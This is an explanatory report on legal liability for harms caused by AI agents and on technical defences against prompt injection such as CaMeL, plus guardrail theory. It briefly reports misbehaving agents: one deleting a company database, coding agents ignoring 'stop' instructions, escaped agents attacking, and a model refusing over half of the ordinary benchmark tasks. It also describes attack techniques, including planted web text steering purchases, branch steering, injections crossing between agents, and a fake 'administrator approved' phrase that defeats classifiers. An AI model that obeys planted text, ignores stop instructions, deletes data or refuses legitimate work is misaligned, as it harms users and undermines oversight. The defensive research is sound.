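The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except for the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small businesses (Januschewsky, 2026), notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage will no longer apply, making small claims possible. The directive leaves pure economic loss to other laws.

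The traveller with the $2,400 ticket therefore gets nothing from the directive, because nobody was hurt, no property was damaged, and no data was lost. That is true however badly the assistant malfunctioned and however easily the traveller could prove it. The traveller can still rely on the contract with the deployer or on the rules about unauthorised payments.

A family that loses its photographs has a better claim. If a defective agent asked to free up space on a home computer deletes 20,000 pictures, and a recovery firm charges €900 to restore them, the manufacturer owes the family €900. If the family can restore the pictures from a backup for free, there may be no material loss to compensate.

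Some families may receive less compensation for losing their pictures forever than they would have received if the pictures had been recovered. If nobody can recover them, there is no recovery bill to claim, and family photographs have almost no market value. The loss is mainly sentimental, and the directive makes such losses payable only as far as national law allows.

A wiped business database falls outside the directive for two reasons. A company such as PocketOS is not a natural person, and its booking records are professional data. A self-employed photographer is a natural person but still could not claim for work files. The rule is stricter for data than for objects. If a defective product destroys a laptop used for both work and family life, the owner can claim for the laptop, but not for any files used even partly for work. The law professor whose agent deleted a year of lecture notes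 would have had no claim for them in Europe either.

According to the preamble, this stricter line is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A better reason is that businesses can insure their data and negotiate contracts, though a small company like PocketOS can do little negotiating. As a result, the directive is weakest on lost money and damage to companies' data, which make up much of the harm AI agents have done so far.

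The Directive does give manufacturers a good reason to make deletions reversible, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay. If an agent can delete photographs only by moving them to a folder it cannot empty, a user who notices in time can recover them, and the manufacturer has nothing to pay.

### Twenty-seven national laws

An EU directive sets out what member states' national laws must contain. With few exceptions, a private person cannot use a directive to sue a company until the country has passed a law to carry it out, a step called transposition. All 27 member states had to transpose the Product Liability Directive by December 9, 2026.

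Many member states were late in writing the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, lists three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has finished since then. Its parliament, the Bundestag, had scheduled the vote for October 8, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it passed the law that month, to apply from December 9. Januschewsky found that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on November 12.

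If a country is late to adopt the directive, its courts will generally keep applying the old national rules. If the same agent deleted the photographs of a family in Munich and a family in Madrid on the same day, only the Munich family could be sure of having a claim under the new rules.

The national laws will also differ somewhat, even though the directive forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient unless it says otherwise. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, as the directive permits, while Germany keeps the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden propose to make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. The directive does not expressly permit that change, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is allowed.

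### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules. It would have covered some of the losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It dealt with fault-based claims, and both companies and consumers could have used it.

The proposal mainly dealt with proof. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes software for screening job applicants. If a claimant showed that the defendant had broken a duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused what the AI system did, though the defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

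Under the proposal, the traveller in the ticket case would still have had to show that the deployer was careless, perhaps because it let the assistant spend without limit. The court might then have presumed that this carelessness led to the purchase. National law would still have determined whether the traveller could recover lost money, and French courts are more willing than German ones to award compensation for such losses.

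The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In its work programme for that year, the Commission had also said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal.

The attacks by escaped AI agents in 2026 revived the subject. On October 22, the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari,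 a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, that parts of it are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

The charger comparison helps van Sparrentak's argument less than it seems to, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats software like a charger. If either one injures someone or destroys their belongings, the manufacturer is liable without fault. But an AI agent can also cause purely financial losses, for example by buying the wrong plane ticket. A charger doesn't cause losses of that kind, and the directive doesn't cover them.

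Her point about testing is stronger. The directive spares a manufacturer that can show it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Testing a model in California that nobody can buy would probably not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service, even if the model broke into a computer in Paris and deleted someone's family photographs. A test inside the EU would be harder to classify, because the directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer.

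Kokalari's answer leaves out compensation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, explains in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that since August 2 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI and to fine them. Fines may make future incidents less likely, but victims do not receive the money. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly, since Uuk counts Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right, among the politicians who see gaps in the law.

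Kokalari has a reasonable case for waiting. The product rules have only just begun to apply, and no court has interpreted them. A second directive would take years to agree and transpose. But waiting will not help companies, or people who have lost only money, because the Product Liability Directive explicitly excludes their losses.

### The person in the driving seat

If a car drives itself through a red light, the person behind the wheel did not choose to do it, but criminal law has traditionally held the driver responsible. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses this by creating a legal role called the *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. Under section 47, the user-in-charge generally does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives.

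A company called the *authorised self-driving entity*, often the car's manufacturer, must answer instead. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have one, listed on a public register. A licensed operator must also oversee any vehicle that can travel with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi carrying only passengers.

If a self-driving car runs the red light, the state deals with the company mainly as a regulator, and the company does not simply take over the driver's criminal liability. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* lists sanctions including fines, orders to comply with the rules or provide redress, and, in serious cases, suspension of an operator's licence. Criminal liability can follow if false safety information leads to death or serious injury. A regulator can respond to a pattern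 of errors across thousands of cars, which is impossible when prosecuting one driver at a time. But a bereaved family might see nobody stand trial for driving that would have sent a human to prison.

Before any of this applies, the government has to approve the feature. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the standard, which requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The authorisation must also specify how the user switches the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances it can be used. If the software only lets self-driving start on a motorway, that is a structural barrier to starting it in a town, provided the car's location data is always correct. The safety standard is probabilistic, because careful and competent human drivers also have accidents.

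### The insurer pays first

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims, which immunity from prosecution does not provide. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the 2024 Act as building on this law. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people who are injured or whose property is damaged, including the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible.

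If such a car hits a cyclist and causes £40,000 of harm, the cyclist suffers the loss first but does not need to find out whether a sensor, a software update or a map was to blame. The insurer pays the £40,000 and has the money and expertise to pursue the manufacturer. The manufacturer bears the loss if that claim succeeds; otherwise the insurer bears it and spreads it over its customers' premiums. The cyclist's compensation may be lower if the cyclist was partly at fault, but it does not depend on the outcome of the insurer's claim.

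The user still has duties. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* contains exceptions to the immunity and otherwise treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The Law Commissions, whose proposals the Act largely follows, wanted the user to remain responsible for non-driving matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. The user must also be fit to drive and take over when the car signals a handover, after which the immunity ends. Under the 2018 Act, a policyholder who makes forbidden software changes, or knowingly fails to install a safety-critical update, can lose cover and may have to repay the insurer.

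Section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives some protection to users who act in good faith but could not keep track of official decisions. It can preserve their immunity if they relied on a vehicle's old authorisation after the government had varied, suspended or withdrawn it.

Most of this arrangement is probably not yet in operation. The sections on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The 2018 insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. Someone using ordinary driver assistance in Britain today is still the driver, even with their hands off the wheel.

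### The moral crumple zone

The immunity is meant to solve a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. The operator is usually the person closest to the accident, but may have had very little control over what the machine did.

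A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had detected her several seconds earlier but kept misjudging what she was and where she was going. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been watching a video on her phone. But Uber had designed a job that required someone to stay alert for hours with usually nothing to do.

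The British immunity would remove a large part of this crumple zone. A user-in-charge may stop watching the road, and a court could not convict them of careless driving because the car failed to detect a cyclist. The risk of blame becomes more concentrated around the handover. If a car prompts someone who has been reading for half an hour to take over before complicated roadworks, that person becomes the driver when the situation is hardest to understand. A long warning period would help. The user also depends on the car's records to show whether the self-driving feature was on, and the carmaker will usually have designed those records.

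Users of AI agents have no comparable immunity. Citi's terms come close to creating a moral crumple zone by contract, because they count an outside agent's acts as the customer's own even after a hack. An approval button can have the same effect, because the deployer can blame the user who clicked it even though the assistant chose the fare and wrote the summary.

### A claim for the injured and a shield for the user

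The two laws protect different people. The EU directive gives the injured person a claim against a manufacturer but does not protect a user whom others blame. Suppose a man in Germany tells an agent to clean up a shared drive, and it deletes his neighbour's family photographs. If the agent was defective, the neighbour can claim from its manufacturer, and the man's careless instructions do not reduce what the manufacturer owes. But the neighbour could also sue the man for negligence, and national law might let the manufacturer recover part of its payment from him.

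The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user from criminal blame but relies on the 2018 Act to compensate victims. This compensation is easier to obtain than compensation under the directive. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, whereas the family with the missing photographs must establish a defect, though a presumption may help them. The cyclist also knows whom to claim from, because British law already requires motorists to have insurance.

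An equivalent system for the plane ticket would need a company legally responsible for the assistant, an insurer that refunds travellers before anyone argues about fault, and a rule that travellers are not liable for purchases outside the limits they set. The hardest part would be deciding when the assistant is in charge. A self-driving feature is either on or off, and the car can record which. By contrast, a traveller may choose the destination, let the assistant select the flight, change the date and then approve the price, so no single moment separates the user's decisions from the software's.

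Even then, copying the British rules on compensation would not be enough. Like the EU directive, the 2018 Act covers injury and property damage, and a traveller whose only loss is $2,400 has suffered neither.

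## CaMeL: separating a user's instructions from untrusted text

Neither the EU directive nor the British rules would entitle the traveller to a refund for the $2,400 ticket, so the traveller would be better off with an assistant that never buys it. The stranger behind the prompt injection had no card or access to the traveller's accounts, but used the authority the traveller had given the assistant. The order looked to the airline and the bank like any other from that customer. The loss therefore tends to stay with the user or the deployer, unless one of them can find the stranger.

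In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It keeps planted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do, rather than relying on a model to recognise that text.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a similar problem with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. A computing company let its customers use the compiler, which saved some of its output in whatever file the customer named. The compiler also had permission to write to the directory that held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the customer had no right to change that file. Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, meaning a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate powers.

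The compiler's problem can be fixed by requiring customers to hand over their own permission for a file along with its name. The compiler can then use that permission instead of its own, and a customer who names the billing file has no permission for it to hand over. Programmers call a permission passed along with a request a *capability*, which is where CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", gets its name.

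Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards prompt injection as a harder version of the same problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, it suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the model does not distinguish instructions from data. The model receives the traveller's request and the stranger's line as one stretch of text, whereas a compiler receives the file name in a separate field. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's David C. as arguing that developers can only reduce the risk and its impact, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

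### How often injections succeed

Most defences, including better training and filters, make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, and their results depend heavily on the environment the agent works in. VentureBeat reports figures from the developer's February 2026 safety report, or system card, for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

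If the attempts had been independent, the formula in the first section would give 86% after only ten. The lower figure after 200 suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others. This should not much reassure a traveller whose assistant clicks through booking websites, because that task is much closer to the second setting than to the first.

Newer models resist attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested each of several unprotected models on 949 tasks under attack. The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large competition where attackers could adapt, some attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

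Filters can also make an agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that one filter stopped every fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Users may be able to reduce the risk by making their requests more specific. In the same paper's banking tests on an older, undefended model, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent and 13.9% when the request specified everything.

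### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of the steps:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request but no web pages, emails or other untrusted text. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the language Python, that sets out the whole task.
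2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price or an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy examines the call and the labels on its inputs, then allows or denies it.

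For the plane ticket, the privileged model might write this program:

```
1  pages = search_web("Boston to Denver, 12 May")
2  fares = ask_reader(pages, "List airline, code, price, refundable")
3  good  = [f for f in fares if f.refundable and f.price < 600]
4  if good:
5      pick = cheapest(good)
6      buy_ticket(pick.airline, pick.code, limit=600)
7  else:
8      tell_user("No refundable fare under $600")
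```

Line 1 fetches several web pages, including the one with the planted text. The interpreter stores them under the name `pages` and labels them as coming from the web. The privileged model has already written the program and never receives the pages.

On line 2, the quarantined model reads the planted instruction to book a particular fare immediately. CaMeL stops the instruction here because this model can only fill in a list of fares. Even if it treats the instruction as genuine, it cannot book anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that in a design of this kind, an injection cannot add a tool call and can only make an answer wrong.

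A wrong answer can still do harm. Line 3 keeps the refundable fares under $600, and it would exclude the $2,400 ticket if the data were accurate. But the data comes from a model that has just read the stranger's text, and that model might list the $2,400 fare as refundable at $550, or list every legitimate fare as non-refundable.

Line 4 then determines whether the program buys a ticket or reports failure. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls manipulating such a choice *branch steering*. The stranger cannot add a branch to the program but can influence which existing branch it takes. Similarly, a false price could make line 5 select the fare the stranger wants.

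The policy check comes on line 6, before any money moves. The labels show that the $600 limit came from the user, while the airline and the fare code came from the web. If the airline's booking system enforces the limit, it will refuse to sell the $2,400 ticket that was falsely priced at $550. A non-refundable ticket that really costs $590 is harder to stop, because if the quarantined model has called it refundable, it passes lines 3 to 5 and is within the limit.

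A strict policy could refuse any purchase whose fare code came from an untrusted page. That would block the bad purchase but also nearly every good one, since the traveller wanted the assistant to find a fare on the web. A better policy would accept refund terms only from the airline's own system, for example in a cart the airline has signed. The lie on the web page would then make no difference, provided the airline describes its fares correctly.

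Even without a policy, the stranger can do much less than before. The program has no line that emails the traveller's passport details, tops up the card or buys a second ticket, so planted text cannot cause any of these actions.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the central guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The agent can carry out only a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text may affect which branches of the plan the agent takes but cannot add new ones. If the deployer has set policies, the interpreter applies them to every tool call.

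This protection is structural, so it depends on assumptions. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, CaMeL and similar systems assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Someone must also have labelled the data sources correctly and written suitable policies. The guarantee does not cover mistakes that no attacker caused. If the privileged model misreads the request and writes the wrong airport into line 1, CaMeL will carry out the wrong plan.

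CaMeL's interpreter must also track every influence of one value on another, but it does not. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that it can miss what a program reveals by *not* doing something. If a program skips a step because an account balance is high, the unchanged result reveals something about the balance, yet CaMeL does not label that result as private. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and its creators called work towards one a "crucial direction". The gap is more worrying for an agent that handles secrets than for one that buys a ticket.

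The guarantee can also fail when a deployer connects several agents that each use CaMeL. Suppose one agent searches for fares and sends a summary to another that handles payments. The payment agent treats the summary as its user's instruction, so any text planted in it goes straight to the privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL had crossed between agents in this way. No attack succeeded against their version, multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels.

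Separating a user's instructions from untrusted text doesn't help a user who asks an agent to obey a document, because that request gives the document's author the authority CaMeL is supposed to withhold. In one banking test, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues report that the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever instruction the file contained. With CaMeL's policies off, text planted in the file then worked as well as it would have on an ordinary agent.

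### The cost in usefulness

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 35 attackers' goals and 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. With policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and the attack succeeded in 5 of 622 attacked runs. With policies on, no attack succeeded in 588 attacked runs, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model.

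The policies eliminated the attacks' 0.8% success rate but also prevented almost half the useful work. A bank might accept that trade-off, because 0.8% of 10,000 attacked payments is 80 losses, and real attackers may succeed more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks. A traveller whose assistant fails at most bookings would probably switch to a less strict one.

Besides its strict policies, CaMeL is less useful because it has to plan before it has read anything, whereas an ordinary agent reads a page and then decides what to do next. If the airline's site unexpectedly asks which of two airports the traveller prefers, an ordinary agent can look in the traveller's calendar, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to this early commitment to a plan.

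Better models write better plans, so the protection reduces task completion less. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed on the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with no policies enabled. The figures for Claude Fable 5 cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% |
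| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 84% |

Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by only 13. The trend is uneven, though, because on a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points but Fable 5 lost 21. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks on the first benchmark even though they contained no attack, possibly because they resembled a security test.

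The approach still has large drawbacks for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, as many booking assistants do. The program has to anticipate pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such work averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 on AgentDojo. Their system kept 57% of a leading model's performance when it could try each task five times, and 28% with a single try. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge). Policies are harder to write too, because "click at this point" could mean anything from closing an advertisement to paying for a ticket.

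The most convincing progress in 2026 is Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues. It always enforces its policies, yet it completed 75% of the same banking tasks with each of two models and 65% with a third, about twice CaMeL's score with policies on. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. The software that runs Randori also has computer-checked proofs that its tracking is sound, which CaMeL lacks. The comparison uses only 16 tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

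Randori gets much of this usefulness from *endorsement*. Before reading anything untrusted, the planning model can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted for a particular purpose. This is needed when, for example, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. Without endorsement, the score with one model fell from 75% to 62.5%. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. With endorsement switched off, Randori blocked the attack, but it could not have paid a legitimate bill either.

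Other successors weaken the guarantee to become more useful. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a system that lets short hints derived from untrusted text reach the protected agent after a detector has checked each one. Its security claim assumes that short injections rarely work against leading models. That may be true today, but it describes how models usually behave, so the protection is partly probabilistic.

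These results also bear on who should pay. A deployer sued for negligence might argue that no training method stops every injection. The traveller's lawyer can now answer that the deployer could have kept the web page away from the model that decides what to buy. The deployer would reply that this would have ruined its product. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, lost usefulness counts as part of the burden of a precaution, so this reply weakens each time a successor to CaMeL reduces that loss.

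### Who writes the policies

Much of CaMeL's value depends on rules that somebody has to write. Peters-Gill and colleagues left these rules out of their tests partly because they would have had to choose arbitrarily among many possible ones. We cannot expect a traveller to write a Python function about fare codes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers, the companies whose services agents use, and users themselves. This description is accurate, but it could let each party assume that another has written a necessary rule, such as one about refunds.

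The deployer is usually the best candidate to write the policies. It knows which tools its assistant has, and it can write one policy on refund terms for all its customers. The traveller then only has to supply the $600 limit and the word "refundable".

Software can help to turn such requests into rules. In CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, an AI model drafts formal requirements from the user's request, and ordinary software rejects any that are malformed. A checker then examines the whole plan before the agent calls any tools. It could enforce a rule about order, such as never buying a ticket before the airline has confirmed the refund terms. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker reports how, and the privileged model tries again. Finding a problem at this stage is better than finding it halfway through a booking, though the checker may also reject some safe plans. The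 main weakness is that the model may draft the wrong requirements. If it leaves out the word "refundable", the checker will enforce a rule that does not protect the traveller.

### Fewer and better confirmations

When a policy would deny a call, the system can ask the user instead. This allows many more tasks to be completed, but each extra request makes the user more likely to approve out of habit. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore count how often an agent has to ask. On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that sought approval for every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Tracking where data came from cut this to 32, because the agent didn't have to ask when no untrusted text had influenced the action. FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system similar to CaMeL, needed 19.

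Their new agent, Prudentia, receives the policies in advance and plans around them. With a different model, it needed 19 approvals where FIDES needed 37, and completed 73% of tasks, against 76% for FIDES. It can also ask the user once to approve a piece of text, such as an email that lists ten errands, instead of asking about each action that follows from it.

Users who are asked fewer questions should pay more attention to each one, but each answer also matters more. A user who approves the email has approved all ten errands, including any that a stranger added. Kolluri and colleagues' security results assume that a person would notice and refuse a harmful request, an assumption that fails when users are tired.

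The interpreter's labels record where each fact came from, so they could make the remaining questions more useful. A traveller asked to approve "refundable ticket, $590" has no reason to hesitate. If the traveller were also told that the word "refundable" came from a comparison website and that the airline had not confirmed it, they would know what to check before paying. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing users the origin of data in this way, but have not yet designed or tested such a screen.

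## Guardrails outside the model: which rules can be enforced with certainty

A CaMeL agent checks each tool call against a policy, so it protects the user only as well as someone can write the policies. Ordinary software can correctly enforce "spend no more than $600" every time, whatever the model outputs, but no software can do that for "buy the ticket the user would want". Computer scientists explained part of the reason before AI agents existed, when they studied which rules one program can enforce on another.

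### Rules that say "this never happens"

In 2000, Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that a monitor that sees only the program's actions so far can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never spend more than $600" is a safety property, because a payment that takes the total to $601 breaks the rule permanently. Such a monitor can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," because a missing confirmation could still arrive later.

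In 2005, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. If every payment needs a confirmation, such a monitor could hold back each payment until the confirmation comes, then release both. If no confirmation comes, the monitor never sends the payment, so the rule still holds.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to AI agents that send emails and move money. He assumes that a guardrail must decide on each action before it happens and cannot reverse the decision. If a rule requires a confirmation after every payment, the guardrail cannot hold the payment until the confirmation is sent. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent one. Perfect enforcement means stopping every violation without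 ever interfering with an agent that is following the rule. Ray proves that such a guardrail can achieve this only if the rule is a safety property and software can tell whether the next action would break it. The proof covers every possible sequence of proposed actions, so it holds whether the model has misread the task or is obeying planted text.

Designers can often work around this limit. They can reverse the sequence and forbid payment until the airline has confirmed its terms, a rule that is a safety property. They can also make the action reversible for a while, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay on deletions.

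### Three rules for an email and payments assistant

Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. The simplest is that once the user revokes access, the assistant must send nothing further. To enforce this, the guardrail only needs to store whether the user has revoked access. Once it records the revocation, no message can leave through it. But if the user types "stop" into the chat and the model has to pass it on, the protection depends on the model again, and coding agents have acknowledged such instructions and carried on. A button that changes the guardrail's record directly avoids relying on the model.

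A second rule caps how much the assistant can send to any one recipient in a day. The guardrail keeps a daily total for each recipient and checks whether a proposed transfer would push it over the cap. With a $600 cap and $450 already sent, it would allow a transfer of $150 but block one of $200. The cap is certain to hold as long as the guardrail reads the amount from the transfer itself and uses a clock the agent cannot change. If the agent could supply the date, it could reset the total by entering a later one.

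Even with a perfect clock, the rule limits only the daily total sent to each account. Two transfers of $600, one just before midnight and one just after, both comply. So do four transfers of $600 to four accounts that belong to the same thief. A separate cap on the total for all recipients would stop the four-account scheme, and a guardrail can enforce that cap just as exactly.

The third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone not on an approved list. Software can compare an address with a list without error, but it can't reliably tell whether a text contains personal data. "Her treatment finished on Tuesday, so the room is free" names nobody but could still reveal a patient's illness to someone who knows the ward. The guardrail therefore needs a classifier, usually another AI model, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. A company that wants certainty can drop the classifier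 and forbid all email to unapproved addresses, but this would also block many harmless messages.

### What a fallible classifier costs

A classifier gives each action a risk score, and the guardrail blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. For any given rate of missed violations, there is a minimum number of legitimate actions that even the best classifier using the same information would wrongly block.

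Ray measured this trade-off with 23 AI models, which scored the ordinary tasks and attackers' goals from AgentDojo. He set each model's threshold with a standard method that uses known violations to keep the expected share of misses under a target. With a target of 5%, every model blocked everything, because about 18 examples of violations are too few to guarantee a rate that low. With a target of 10%, Google's small Gemma-2-9B model missed about 1% of the harmful requests but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. The test was small, and the models read only an instruction without any context. More examples and better models would improve the results.

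Some models assess risk much better when given the source of an instruction. In another test, Ray showed models the same action twice, once as the user's own request and once as an instruction from untrusted text. One mid-sized model gave the untrusted version a higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs, while a smaller one mostly scored the two versions the same. Labels that record the source of text, like those in CaMeL, could therefore make a fallible classifier more useful.

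An attacker can also target the classifier. Ray tested 11 models on the harmful requests after adding a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved them. The phrase raised the miss rate of 8 models by between 20 and 60 percentage points. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to the error rate under attack.

Blocking changes what an agent does next, which makes the effect of a guardrail harder to predict. Ray ran a small agent through 949 attacked tasks with no guardrail, a loose one and a strict one:

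| Guardrail | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Loose | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the strict guardrail prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was on. The loose one prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. A company that tests a classifier on recordings of past sessions would miss these new successful attacks, because the recordings don't show how the agent responds to being blocked.

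### "Buy the ticket the user would want"

The rule "never buy a ticket the user would not want" has the right form for a guardrail. It is a safety property, because each bad purchase happens at a definite moment. But to enforce it, the guardrail would have to check what the user wants, and the record of actions does not contain that information. It does not show that this traveller would pay $40 more to avoid a 6 a.m. departure, and the traveller may not know it either until the choice comes up.

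A deployer can replace the wish with rules that software can check, such as a price under $600, a refundable fare according to the airline's signed offer, and the right airports and date. These rules would have stopped the $2,400 purchase, but they would still allow a ticket with a fourteen-hour stopover and reject a perfect flight at $605. More rules would exclude more bad tickets, but also more good ones.

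The guardrail can instead send the decision to the traveller, who is the best available source on what they want. Ray's proof covers this arrangement only if the person never approves a violation, and someone who has clicked "approve" fifty times in a row can't be relied on to meet that condition.

### How many real requirements are exact rules

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how much of what companies need from their agents can be written as exact rules. They call checks that use ordinary code rather than an AI model *symbolic guardrails*. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

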